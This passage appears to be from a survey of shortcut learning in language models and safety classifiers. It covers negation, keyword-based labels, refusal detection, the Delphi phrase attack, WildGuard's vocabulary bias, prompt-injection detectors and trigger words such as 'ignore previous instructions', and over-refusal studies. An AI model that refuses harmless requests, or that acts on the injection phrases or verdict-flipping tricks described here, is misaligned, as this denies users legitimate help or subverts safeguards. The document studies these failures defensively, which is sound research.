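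HANS, a challenge set from 2019, tests whether models rely on word overlap to judge entailment. In each example, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only some of the hypotheses follow from their premises. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". A model that treats overlap as proof of entailment will wrongly label the second hypothesis as entailed.

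Joshi and colleagues showed in 2022 that such scores reflect other difficulties as well as reliance on the cue. They compared HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were in the premise. On pairs without entailment, BERT scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa-large, a larger model, scored 56.2% and 93.6%. They attribute the lower HANS scores to constructions such as the passive voice, which are common in HANS and rare in MultiNLI. The MultiNLI pairs may also be too easy, since some could contain another cue, such as an added "not".

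Ravuru and Srivastava's own HANS results support the same conclusion. On pairs without entailment, RoBERTa scored 80.5% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise but 30.2% when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise. In both cases every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so overlap alone cannot explain the difference. All these results are for small models from 2018 and 2019, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

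### Attribution and probes

Attribution methods help an auditor find a cue, whereas edits and challenge sets test one the auditor already suspects. Feature attribution scores each word of an input by its influence on the prediction, often by calculating how much a small change in the word's numerical representation would alter the output. Instance attribution looks for the training examples that most influenced the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two to highlight influential words within influential training examples.

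One test used 100 IMDB reviews that all contained a rating. The best method using only the words of the review placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 78% of the reviews, and the best combined method did so for 99%. This test was easy because the auditor already had reviews containing the artefact. In a user study, nine graduate students looked for cues that the researchers had planted in the training data. They identified 3.7% of the cues with training examples alone, 31.6% with highlighted words and 47.0% with the combined method.

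Attribution suggests cues that a model may use, but confirming them requires editing the input. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that for a question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" the most influential training examples often had the same form. They changed the test questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed.

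A probe trained to detect a cue in a model's activations provides weaker evidence, because a model can represent information without using it. Singh tries to address this by comparing the probe's direction for the cue with another probe's direction for the task label. The measure is the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. Singh expects a cue to do little harm when the similarity is low.

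One of the study's own results shows that a low similarity is no evidence that a model ignores the cue. Singh planted the prefixes "Speaker 1:" and "Speaker 2:" in SST-2 as cues for positive and negative. The similarity in the Llama model was only 0.007, yet its accuracy was 30 points lower on sentences without the prefix than on sentences with it. For word overlap in MultiNLI, the similarity was higher but the gap was smaller, at 15 points.

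### When a reaction to "not" is understanding

Negation is harder to test than a planted prefix, because a competent reader has to react to it. In Joshi and colleagues' example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". The table compares three ways of editing this pair.

| Edit | Correct label afterwards | Effect on a model that equates "not" with contradiction |
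|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | Entailment | It drops contradiction, as a good reader would |
| Replace "will not grow" with "will stay the same" | Contradiction | It becomes less sure of contradiction |
| Change the premise to "The differential is fixed for good" | Entailment | It still predicts contradiction |

Only the second and third edits distinguish using the shortcut from understanding the text. *UNMASK* uses the second kind of edit, and contrast sets use the third.

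Recent language models often make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to "not". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores of two possible next words. Adding the negation moved the scores towards the correct word in 95% to 98% of cases, but that word scored higher than the alternative in only 45% to 58%. A shift in the right direction therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer, which is another reason to report final labels as well as changes in probability.

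Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors on negated prompts to the model's later layers, which promote words associated with the subject (such as "fly" for "bird") regardless of the negation. Disabling attention in the later layers raised one Llama model's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. They chose the best starting layer using the same prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Still, it suggests that the model processes negation but a shortcut then overrides the result.

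Larger commercial models have similar trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Some repeats may come from models treating the odd question as the user's mistake, although the researchers checked that the questions were unambiguous. Neither study tested natural language inference, so the results may not carry over to MultiNLI.

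A model may also change its answer without understanding the negation. Yoon and colleagues found that models tend to suppress the original answer and promote a default answer of the same type, such as Paris for capitals. Zhou and colleagues instead found that models mostly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". The prompts may explain the difference, since "not a gas" suggests obvious alternatives, unlike "not the capital of Spain".

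Yoon and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on negated questions. After training, it changed its answer on 97% of new questions from the same source, up from 58%. But within each type of question, one stock answer now made up about 92% of its responses, up from 9%. When the question excluded that stock answer, the model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. Without those cases, researchers would have mistaken a new shortcut for an understanding of negation.

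## Words such as "safe", "ethical" and "morally"

Unlike "not", words such as "safe", "ethical" and "morally" seem to name what a researcher wants to measure, which makes them misleading in two ways. A researcher may use the word as the labelling rule, counting any text that contains "safe" as being about safety. Or a model may respond to the word instead of the conduct the text describes.

When a keyword rule assigns the labels, the keyword and the label always match, so an auditor cannot expose the rule by counting words against those labels. The auditor needs labels from another source, usually human readers.

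### Labels made by matching strings

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to think about safety at greater length before answering more complex harmful prompts. To motivate the method, they measured how much of one small Qwen model's reasoning was about safety. They split the written reasoning at full stops and counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained any of about 20 strings, including "safe", "harm", "risk", "hate", "ethic" and "cannot".

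Wei and colleagues write that this rule has "sufficiently good accuracy", because safety reasoning commonly contains at least one of the strings. They give no figure, and their reason only concerns sentences that the rule might miss, not how many other sentences contain the same strings. All the sentences in this table are invented.

| Invented sentence | String matched | Is it about safety? |
|---|---|---|
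| This request is unsafe. | safe | Yes, and it judges the request harmful |
| This request is not safe. | safe | Yes, and it judges the request harmful |
| This request is safe. | safe | Yes, and it judges the request harmless |
| The number of apples cannot be negative. | cannot | No |
| Whatever the user picks, add two. | hate (inside "Whatever") | No |
| This would help someone build a bomb, so I will decline. | none | Yes, and it judges the request harmful |

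The rule correctly matches all of the first three if it only needs to identify sentences about safety. But Wei and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that each step of safety reasoning picks out the harmful part of the prompt and pushes the model towards refusing. A sentence that declares the request safe would push the model towards complying, yet it adds just as much to the count.

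The string "cannot" causes a more serious problem. On the plain harmful prompts of the SorryBench benchmark, safety reasoning made up 36.8% of the thinking when the model refused and 17.6% when it complied. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that deeper safety reasoning makes a model more robust. But a model that is about to refuse may well write "I cannot help with this" in its thinking, and the rule counts that sentence as safety reasoning. Some of the gap could therefore be a result of the decision to refuse rather than a cause of it. Recounting without "cannot" and "can't" would help show how much. The problem affects the motivation for the method more than the method itself, because a language model, not the keyword list, judges the safety reasoning during training.

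Keyword rules can also sort whole documents. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wanted to know how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They tested the lists on 225 hand-labelled papers, a third of which were about safety, a third about ethics and a third about neither.

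| Keyword list | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90.67% | 41.3% |
| Ethics | 80% | 56% |

These false-positive rates are hard to reconcile with the results for the full collection of 102,329 papers. The unrelated test papers came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but only 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers matched any keyword from either list. Many of the false positives may have been ethics papers that matched safety keywords, or the reverse. If so, the lists are better at finding relevant papers than at telling the two fields apart.

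Roytburg and Miller added a second filter to remove the false positives. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the main topic of each matching paper and told it not to just look for keywords. This cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. The filter kept 98% of the matches from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, but only 35% of those from the language-processing conferences, so the same keywords were far more reliable for ICLR papers. Two annotators checked 120 of the filter's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

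But each remaining paper's field still depended on keywords. A paper counted as "pure" safety if all its matches came from the safety list. The main result, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, therefore depends on vocabulary. People who write together probably share a vocabulary, which could make the two fields look further apart than they are. Gemini also had to name a field for each paper it kept, so comparing its answers with the keyword labels would be an easy check.

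### Scoring refusals by their phrases

Researchers often use a similar rule to decide whether a model has refused a request. They list phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count a response as a refusal if it opens with one of them or, in some versions, contains one anywhere. The lists vary. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes the openings "it is not ethical" and "no,", although "no," could also begin a direct answer to a yes/no question. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) searches the whole response for strings that include "I don't" and "an AI language model", and then has people review the responses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a phrase list from 2024 to find training examples that open with a refusal and then explain it.

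How well such lists agree with human labels depends heavily on the responses. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to decline questions about material they are meant to forget, reports that its patterns matched human annotation in over 95% of sampled cases. Those samples came from training that used the patterns to help shape the model's behaviour, so the training favoured wording that the patterns recognise.

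*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more neutral comparison, using responses to XSTest, a test for needless refusals. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, while WildGuard, a safety model that can also recognise refusals, agreed on 96.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 for phrase matching and 0.93 for WildGuard. These figures exclude responses on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest to classify.

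The position of the phrase also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 responses that a phrase filter had flagged in a study of national bias. All 54 responses that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals. Of the 13 in which the phrase came later, four were substantive answers, all to prompts about North Korea. The filter's precision was therefore 94%, but the check covered only flagged responses, so it did not measure how many refusals the filter missed.

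A phrase list can miss most noncompliant answers when it is used on a different kind of text. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) tested a widely used list of 13 phrases on OpenOrca, a collection of 4.2 million answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to general tasks. In a sample of 450 human-labelled answers, the list found only 4.1% of those marked noncompliant, while WildGuard found 94.1%. The list also produced many false alarms, because "I cannot" often occurs in normal answers. In the full collection, a language-model judge had rated 81% of the flagged answers compliant in all five of its passes.

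Glass and Miron count any answer that fails to deliver the requested content, including a correct remark that a passage does not contain the answer, so the 4.1% is not an error rate for safety refusals. The phrase list comes from research on jailbreaks, where refusals are short and formulaic, and they acknowledge that it targets a narrower class. Their result is better evidence that the definition of refusal can matter as much as the detector. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the same instructions and flagged only 19.5% of the answers that the first judge had unanimously called noncompliant, mostly because it accepted statements that the input did not support an answer.

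A study that scores refusals by matching phrases should therefore publish its list of phrases, state where in the response a phrase has to appear to count, and have people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses.

### The word "morally" inside a model

A cue word can also mislead researchers looking for the parts of a model that handle moral judgement. They often give the model a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and find the components that shift the next word between "justified" and "wrong". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that such a component could be responding to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct, moral or otherwise, or just to the word "morally".

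To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs met the criteria:

- 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground.
- 107 involved another norm (prudence, manners, taste or sound reasoning), such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip.
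- 40 described things, such as the harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought.

Liga and colleagues gave these phrases to 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by just "is". They scored each answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

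Some of the components Liga and colleagues studied were features from sparse autoencoders, which Fomin also used to break down a model's activations. They had 14 dictionaries, their term for an autoencoder's list of features, covering seven of the models. They had found apparently moral features using an older set of pairs, in which the moral phrases ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". The content and the final word therefore always changed together, as context and format did in Devbunova's standard probe.

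Swapping the endings separated the two. These are the average activations of 91 such features in one small Llama model:

| Phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries. When phrases ended in "morally", the located features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. With that ending, a phrase about a harvest activated them almost as much as one about mocking a child. Removing the word cut their activation on moral phrases to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

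Liga and colleagues then tried other cue words. The last column of the next table gives results from a separate search for features on the new pairs. It shows the number of dictionaries in which the features that distinguished moral pairs from other norms outnumbered those that distinguished one group of non-moral norms from another.

| Prompt | Activation of the located features on moral phrases, relative to "is morally" | Dictionaries in which moral pairs stood out |
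|---|---|---|
| "… is morally" | 100% | 12 of 14 |
| "… is ethically" | About four fifths | 7 of 14 |
| "… is socially" | About half | 2 of 14 |
| "… is logically" | About a third | 0 of 14 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | Hardly more than with no cue | 9 of 14 |
| "… is" | 1% to 33% | 3 of 14 |

"Ethically" activates the located features nearly as much as "morally" does, so they do not simply detect one string. They seem to respond to a word of this type at the end of the prompt, where the researchers read the activations, and most strongly to a moral one. The last column is harder to interpret. A moral cue helps distinguish moral pairs even at the start of the sentence, but this may be because "morally" suits those pairs best, and Liga and colleagues say that they cannot determine this from their tests.

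The attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, behaved differently. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues ran the worse version of a pair while copying in that head's output from the better version, and recorded how far the score moved. They then calculated each head's share of the total for that pair:

share of a head = |effect of the head| / sum of |effects| over all heads

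In each model, they compared the combined share of the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality in the earlier search. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio of the share on moral pairs to the share on other normative pairs was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were therefore not specific to morality. They also did not depend on the word, since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

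These heads are probably part of a more general process for evaluating things as good or bad, so "normative" may still be too narrow a description. Without the cue, their share was just as large for phrases about events such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is being judged.

The models respond to more than the word itself. When asked to complete "… is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, so they can tell morality from manners or prudence. The dictionaries captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the feature results describe the dictionaries better than the models. The instruction-tuned models completed raw text outside their usual chat format, so their behaviour in conversation could differ. A monitor built from the located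 features would detect moral vocabulary but could miss a description of cruelty that lacks it.

### Delphi and the added phrase

In 2021, the public found a similar weakness in Delphi, a moral classifier. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, and it correctly judged 92.8% of new examples from the same collection. They emphasised its sensitivity to context. Delphi called "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. A good judge should make these distinctions, because the purpose of an act can change whether it is acceptable.

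Users of the online demo soon found phrases that changed verdicts when they should not have. GeekWire reported that Delphi called genocide wrong but said it was okay if the user added "if it makes everybody happy". An article from The Verge, preserved by the AI Incident Database, reports that the same trick worked for any immoral act, and that adding "without apologizing" made Delphi more likely to condemn harmless acts. According to the article, Delphi also condemned "drunk driving" but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one".

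A high score on held-out examples could not rule this out. Most people who write "if it makes everyone happy" are probably describing something harmless, so the phrase may well have predicted approval in the training data. Nobody seems to have published counts to confirm this.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, also criticised the labels. Delphi answered "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which mixes medical and religious judgements with moral ones. They add that "should" is ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about the speaker's wishes, goals or obligations, and only the last is an ethical matter. A model trained on such labels learns when people use words of approval and disapproval, which is not quite the same as learning what they consider moral.

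According to GeekWire, the researchers added disclaimers, instructions and filters to correct the output, and their institute began changing how it reviews public demos. Jiang and colleagues later replaced the demo's model with an improved version, Delphi+. IFLScience noted that Delphi no longer endorsed genocide. This shows that the known examples no longer produced bad answers, but a filter can block a bad answer even if the model still relies on the phrase.

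### Vary the word, then vary the conduct

Both Delphi and the "morally" study call for a test in two directions, which combines the counterfactual edits and contrast sets of the previous section:

1. Choose descriptions of conduct that range from clearly good to clearly bad, and add some in which nobody's conduct is up for judgement.
2. Hold the conduct fixed and vary the word. Try each description with the suspect word or phrase, with a near-synonym, with an unrelated word of the same kind, and with nothing added. Put the word in more than one position.
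3. Hold the word fixed and vary the conduct. Compare the results for different descriptions that share the same added word.

In the Llama model, changing the final word from neutral to "morally" raised the average activation by 0.143 for moral phrases and 0.095 for neutral ones, or 0.119 on average. Changing the content from neutral to moral raised it by 0.054 when the final word was "morally" and 0.006 when it was neutral, or 0.030 on average. The final word therefore had about four times the effect of the content, and the content had little effect unless the final word was "morally".

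For a classifier such as Delphi, the auditor would compare verdicts instead of activations. Before the test, someone has to decide which changes in the verdict would be correct. For example, "if it makes everyone happy" can reasonably count in favour of a surprise party but cannot excuse genocide. Replacing "morally" with "socially" changes the kind of judgement requested.

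## Checking safety classifiers and refusals

The test suggested for Delphi, which varies the words and then the conduct, also suits safeguard models. These models label prompts as safe or harmful, usually before a chatbot answers them, and can let a harmful prompt through or block a harmless one. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests can make the same two mistakes without a separate classifier. An auditor has to measure both, because reducing one often increases the other.

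### Questions and commands in WildGuard's training data

WildGuard, a safeguard model, is convenient to audit because its developers published its training data, much of which language models wrote. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) ranked the words and punctuation in that data by local mutual information. The five most closely associated with the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words associated with the harmful label included "Write", "Generate" and "Create", but also "the", "to" and "a".

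Safe prompts in this dataset tend to be questions, such as how to beat a difficult level in a video game, while harmful ones tend to be commands, such as an instruction to write a threatening email to a colleague. But commands can be harmless too. Tasawong and colleagues' examples of harmless prompts wrongly labelled "harmful" include a request for a social media campaign that discusses obesity.

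To test whether safeguard models rely on such words, they built prompts by stringing together between 1 and 100 words drawn at random from the 100 most associated with the harmful label. One prompt begins "controversial target from against". They counted every "harmful" verdict as an error because a random string of words contains no request. For comparison, they built other prompts from words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

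They ran this test on WildGuard and on NemoGuard, a safeguard model from Nvidia, using a separate word list for each. Both models generally made more errors as the number of harm-associated words grew, and more than they made with random words. Adding words associated with the safe label to harmful prompts led both models to accept more of those prompts.

The test shows that vocabulary alone can change a verdict, but not how often this happens with real prompts. The test strings look nothing like the training data, and some of the words, such as "controversial", suggest a sensitive subject. The comparison words are also a weak control, because they come from a language model's vocabulary, which includes word fragments and rare symbols. Equally common words with no link to either label would be a better control.

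### Keyword shifts in six benchmarks

Tasawong and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of natural prompts. For each set, they calculated the share of words that were on WildGuard's lists of safe-associated and harm-associated words. In the table, recall is the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard flagged, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Prompts | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harm-associated words in harmless prompts | Recall | Precision |
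|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest (harmless prompts that look harmful, and harmful ones) | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest (WildGuard's own test set) | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench (a larger set of the same kind as XSTest) | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat (messages from real users) | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
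| OpenAI Moderation (messages from real users) | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests and harmless counterparts) | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

In every test set except XSTest, the harmless prompts contain more harm-associated words than safe-associated ones, the reverse of the training data. Precision is also highest on XSTest. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard performs poorly on harmless prompts whose vocabulary differs from its training data.

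Precision is hard to compare between test sets because it falls when a set contains more harmless prompts. The false-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model flags, avoids this problem. The published figures imply that WildGuard wrongly flagged 3 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, 45 of the 100 in JailbreakBench and about three quarters of the 1,319 in OR-Bench.

These rates fit the keyword explanation, but other results do not. The harmful prompts in XSTest have an even higher share of safe-associated words than the harmless ones (36.2%) and about the same share of harm-associated words. A model that only matched keywords would have missed most of them, yet WildGuard caught 91.5%.

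The results for NemoGuard do not fit the explanation. By NemoGuard's own word list, harm-associated words make up 29.9% of the words in XSTest's harmless prompts and only 5.0% in JailbreakBench's. But NemoGuard wrongly flagged about 15% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 26% of JailbreakBench's. Word proportions are therefore a poor guide to where a safeguard model will fail. Like Fomin's held-out datasets, the benchmarks differ in both subject and wording, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

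The ranking of the models is also unreliable. The published average F1 is 79.6 for WildGuard and 78.6 for NemoGuard. However, WildGuard's figure was calculated from its average precision and recall, whereas NemoGuard's is the mean of its six F1 scores. Applying either method to both models puts NemoGuard slightly ahead.

### Subtracting the score of the shuffled prompt

Tasawong and colleagues tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords without retraining it. Their method, counterfactual inference, has three steps:

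1. Shuffle the words of the prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary.
2. Run the model on the shuffled prompt. The score estimates how much the words contribute by themselves.
3. Subtract part of that score from the score of the original prompt.

corrected score = f(prompt) − α × λ × f(shuffled prompt)

Here f is the model's score before conversion to a probability, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are on the keyword list. Suppose a positive score means "harmful", and a harmless command scores 0.5 while its shuffled version scores 2.0. With λ = 0.3 and α = 1, the corrected score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the verdict changes to "safe".

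They corrected for one word list at a time and averaged the results over the six benchmarks:

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 0.6 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| Harm-associated words, α = 1 | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, α = 1 | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Correcting for harm-associated words at full strength raised precision from 69.2 to 75.0 but lowered recall from 93.6 to 86.3. At these average rates, a dataset with 100 harmful prompts would have about 29 false alarms instead of 42, but about 14 missed harmful prompts instead of 6. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. The small gain in F1 is not enough to decide this, because F1 weights precision and recall equally.

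The trade-off shows that the words also help WildGuard reach correct verdicts. A prompt about building a bomb still contains "bomb" after shuffling, so the correction removes useful evidence along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and add that removing a shortcut does not teach a model to recognise intent.

It is also unclear whether the correction does more than make WildGuard more lenient. At full strength, the corrected WildGuard has almost the same average recall and precision as the uncorrected NemoGuard (86.3 and 74.7). Raising the uncorrected WildGuard's threshold for a "harmful" verdict would also trade recall for precision. A fair test would adjust that threshold until recall matched the corrected model's, then compare the two models' precision.

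### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Detectors of prompt injection have a similar problem with words such as "ignore", which is common in attacks ("ignore previous instructions") but also in ordinary requests. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test set to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 words.

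GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless inputs, 113 each with one, two or three of these words, and people checked them. ProtectAIv2, a leading open detector at the time, accepted 86.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 56.6% of the NotInject inputs. In one example from Li and Liu, it flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

Three other detectors accepted less than 6% of NotInject, but they also rejected most ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their failure. Every input in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%, even though Li and Liu describe 50% as random guessing. A NotInject score therefore means little without the share of attacks the detector catches. For example, Llama Guard 3, a general safeguard model from Meta, scored 99.7% on NotInject but caught only 28.3% of attacks.

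Li and Liu also describe a check for a detector's trigger words. They gave their detector every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time, and listed those it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the listed entries, added them to the training data and retrained the detector. Its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 87.3% on NotInject and from 76.0% to 77.4% on attacks. A standard method for suppressing shortcuts gave almost the same accuracy on NotInject, 86.7%, but reduced accuracy on attacks to 65.5%.

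This suggests that the trade-off in WildGuard's results can be avoided. However, the same language model wrote both the new training texts and NotInject, following similar instructions. The retrained detector may partly have learned to treat their shared style as harmless, which would itself be an artefact.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting one trigger token raised false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, which flagged 9.1% of about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of the 113 NotInject inputs with three trigger words. Because the two sets contain different prompts and the second has three trigger words per input, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of inserting one token.

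A better comparison comes from the same inputs with the trigger words removed:

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject inputs flagged | Same inputs flagged without trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

Trigger words seem to account for most of the extra false refusals by ProtectAIv2 but for only about 11 of the 49 percentage points for LakeraGuard. These estimates are rough because deleting words can leave a sentence incomplete. Li and colleagues say that inserting harmless technical terms of similar length, as a control, had no such effect, but they give no figures.

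LakeraGuard's result also conflicts with the earlier study, in which it wrongly flagged 42 NotInject inputs (12.4%). Even if all 42 had contained three trigger words, they would make up only 37% of the three-word group. Either the service or the test method must have changed, so an audit of a commercial detector should record the date and version.

### Harmless text late in a prompt

Li and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a language model to resist prompt injection. Both teach a model to follow the developer's instructions and ignore any instructions in the material it is processing. The researchers applied each method to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then gave the models prompts that each contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions and asked for both answers. The questions came from GPQA (100 graduate-level science questions), MMLU (1,204 questions on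 57 subjects) and AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems).

The effect was largest on MMLU. These are the shares of questions that each model failed to answer:

| Model and training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

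The researchers paired the questions at random, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain these gaps. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned to treat later text as suspicious because attacks usually come late in the training prompts. But they counted any response without a recognisable answer to the question as a refusal, so some of these refusals may be responses that ended after the first answer. Training with StruQ also made responses shorter, which makes this more likely.

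The Llama results are also harder to interpret because the prompt put the second question in a separate field marked as input, where these methods train a model to ignore instructions. Leaving it unanswered may therefore be the intended behaviour, although the system instructions asked for both answers. The published Mistral prompt has both questions in the same field, so the Mistral results are better evidence that position matters.

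### XSTest, OR-Bench and current scores

Even without a separate detector, chatbots can refuse harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023 to measure this. It has 250 hand-written harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about killing a Python process, and a set of harmful prompts for comparison.

OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts. The language model Mixtral 8x7B generated them from toxic words, and several other models checked them. Most researchers use its 1,319 hardest prompts. OR-Bench covers more subjects than a hand-written test could, but its prompts may share patterns typical of Mixtral's output, and some of its labels may be wrong.

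The most recent scores come from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, who used GPT-5.1 to judge whether each model had complied. They tested the original models, versions with ordinary fine-tuning, and versions trained with their own method, GOAL. Both methods used 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model answered.

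| Model | XSTest: original | XSTest: fine-tuned | XSTest: GOAL | OR-Bench: original | OR-Bench: fine-tuned | OR-Bench: GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 69.8% | 80.9% | 92.0% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.0% | 89.8% | 95.1% | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.1% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |

For the Llama models, most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from ordinary fine-tuning on better data, and GOAL added another 11 to 14 points. All three models are from 2023 or early 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how often current chatbots refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 18 frontier models, but only on 141 prompts about biological research.

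### Why chat models refuse harmless prompts

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in the harmful examples used for safety training. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may also learn to refuse the harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

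They extracted triggers by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt with only the harmful content removed. For example, a request for a way to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for a legal way to retrieve them. GPT-4o then rephrased each trigger at three levels, each further from the original. The researchers tested these prompts on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals largely removed, before and after new safety training.

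Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of the most distant rephrasings. This drop is consistent with shared wording causing the refusals, although the distant rephrasings also differ from the harmful prompts in subject. But shared wording cannot be the whole explanation, because with a general set of harmless examples in the mixture, the model also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with requests for crime.

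Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on refusals, gave it ordinary user requests, and compared its activations at the last token of each request with its activations for the triggers. They measured cosine similarity, averaged from the 15th layer onwards. The requests the model refused were more similar to their closest triggers than the requests it answered were.

This similarity is weaker evidence than it appears because it was measured after training, when the model refused about 95% of the triggers. If the model's activations partly represent the decision to refuse, refused requests will resemble triggers whatever caused the refusal. Measuring similarity before training and using it to predict which requests the trained model will refuse would avoid this problem.

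Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread of refusals by how training on one prompt affects another. For a small training step on a harmful prompt x paired with a refusal, they give the approximate relation

change in p(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

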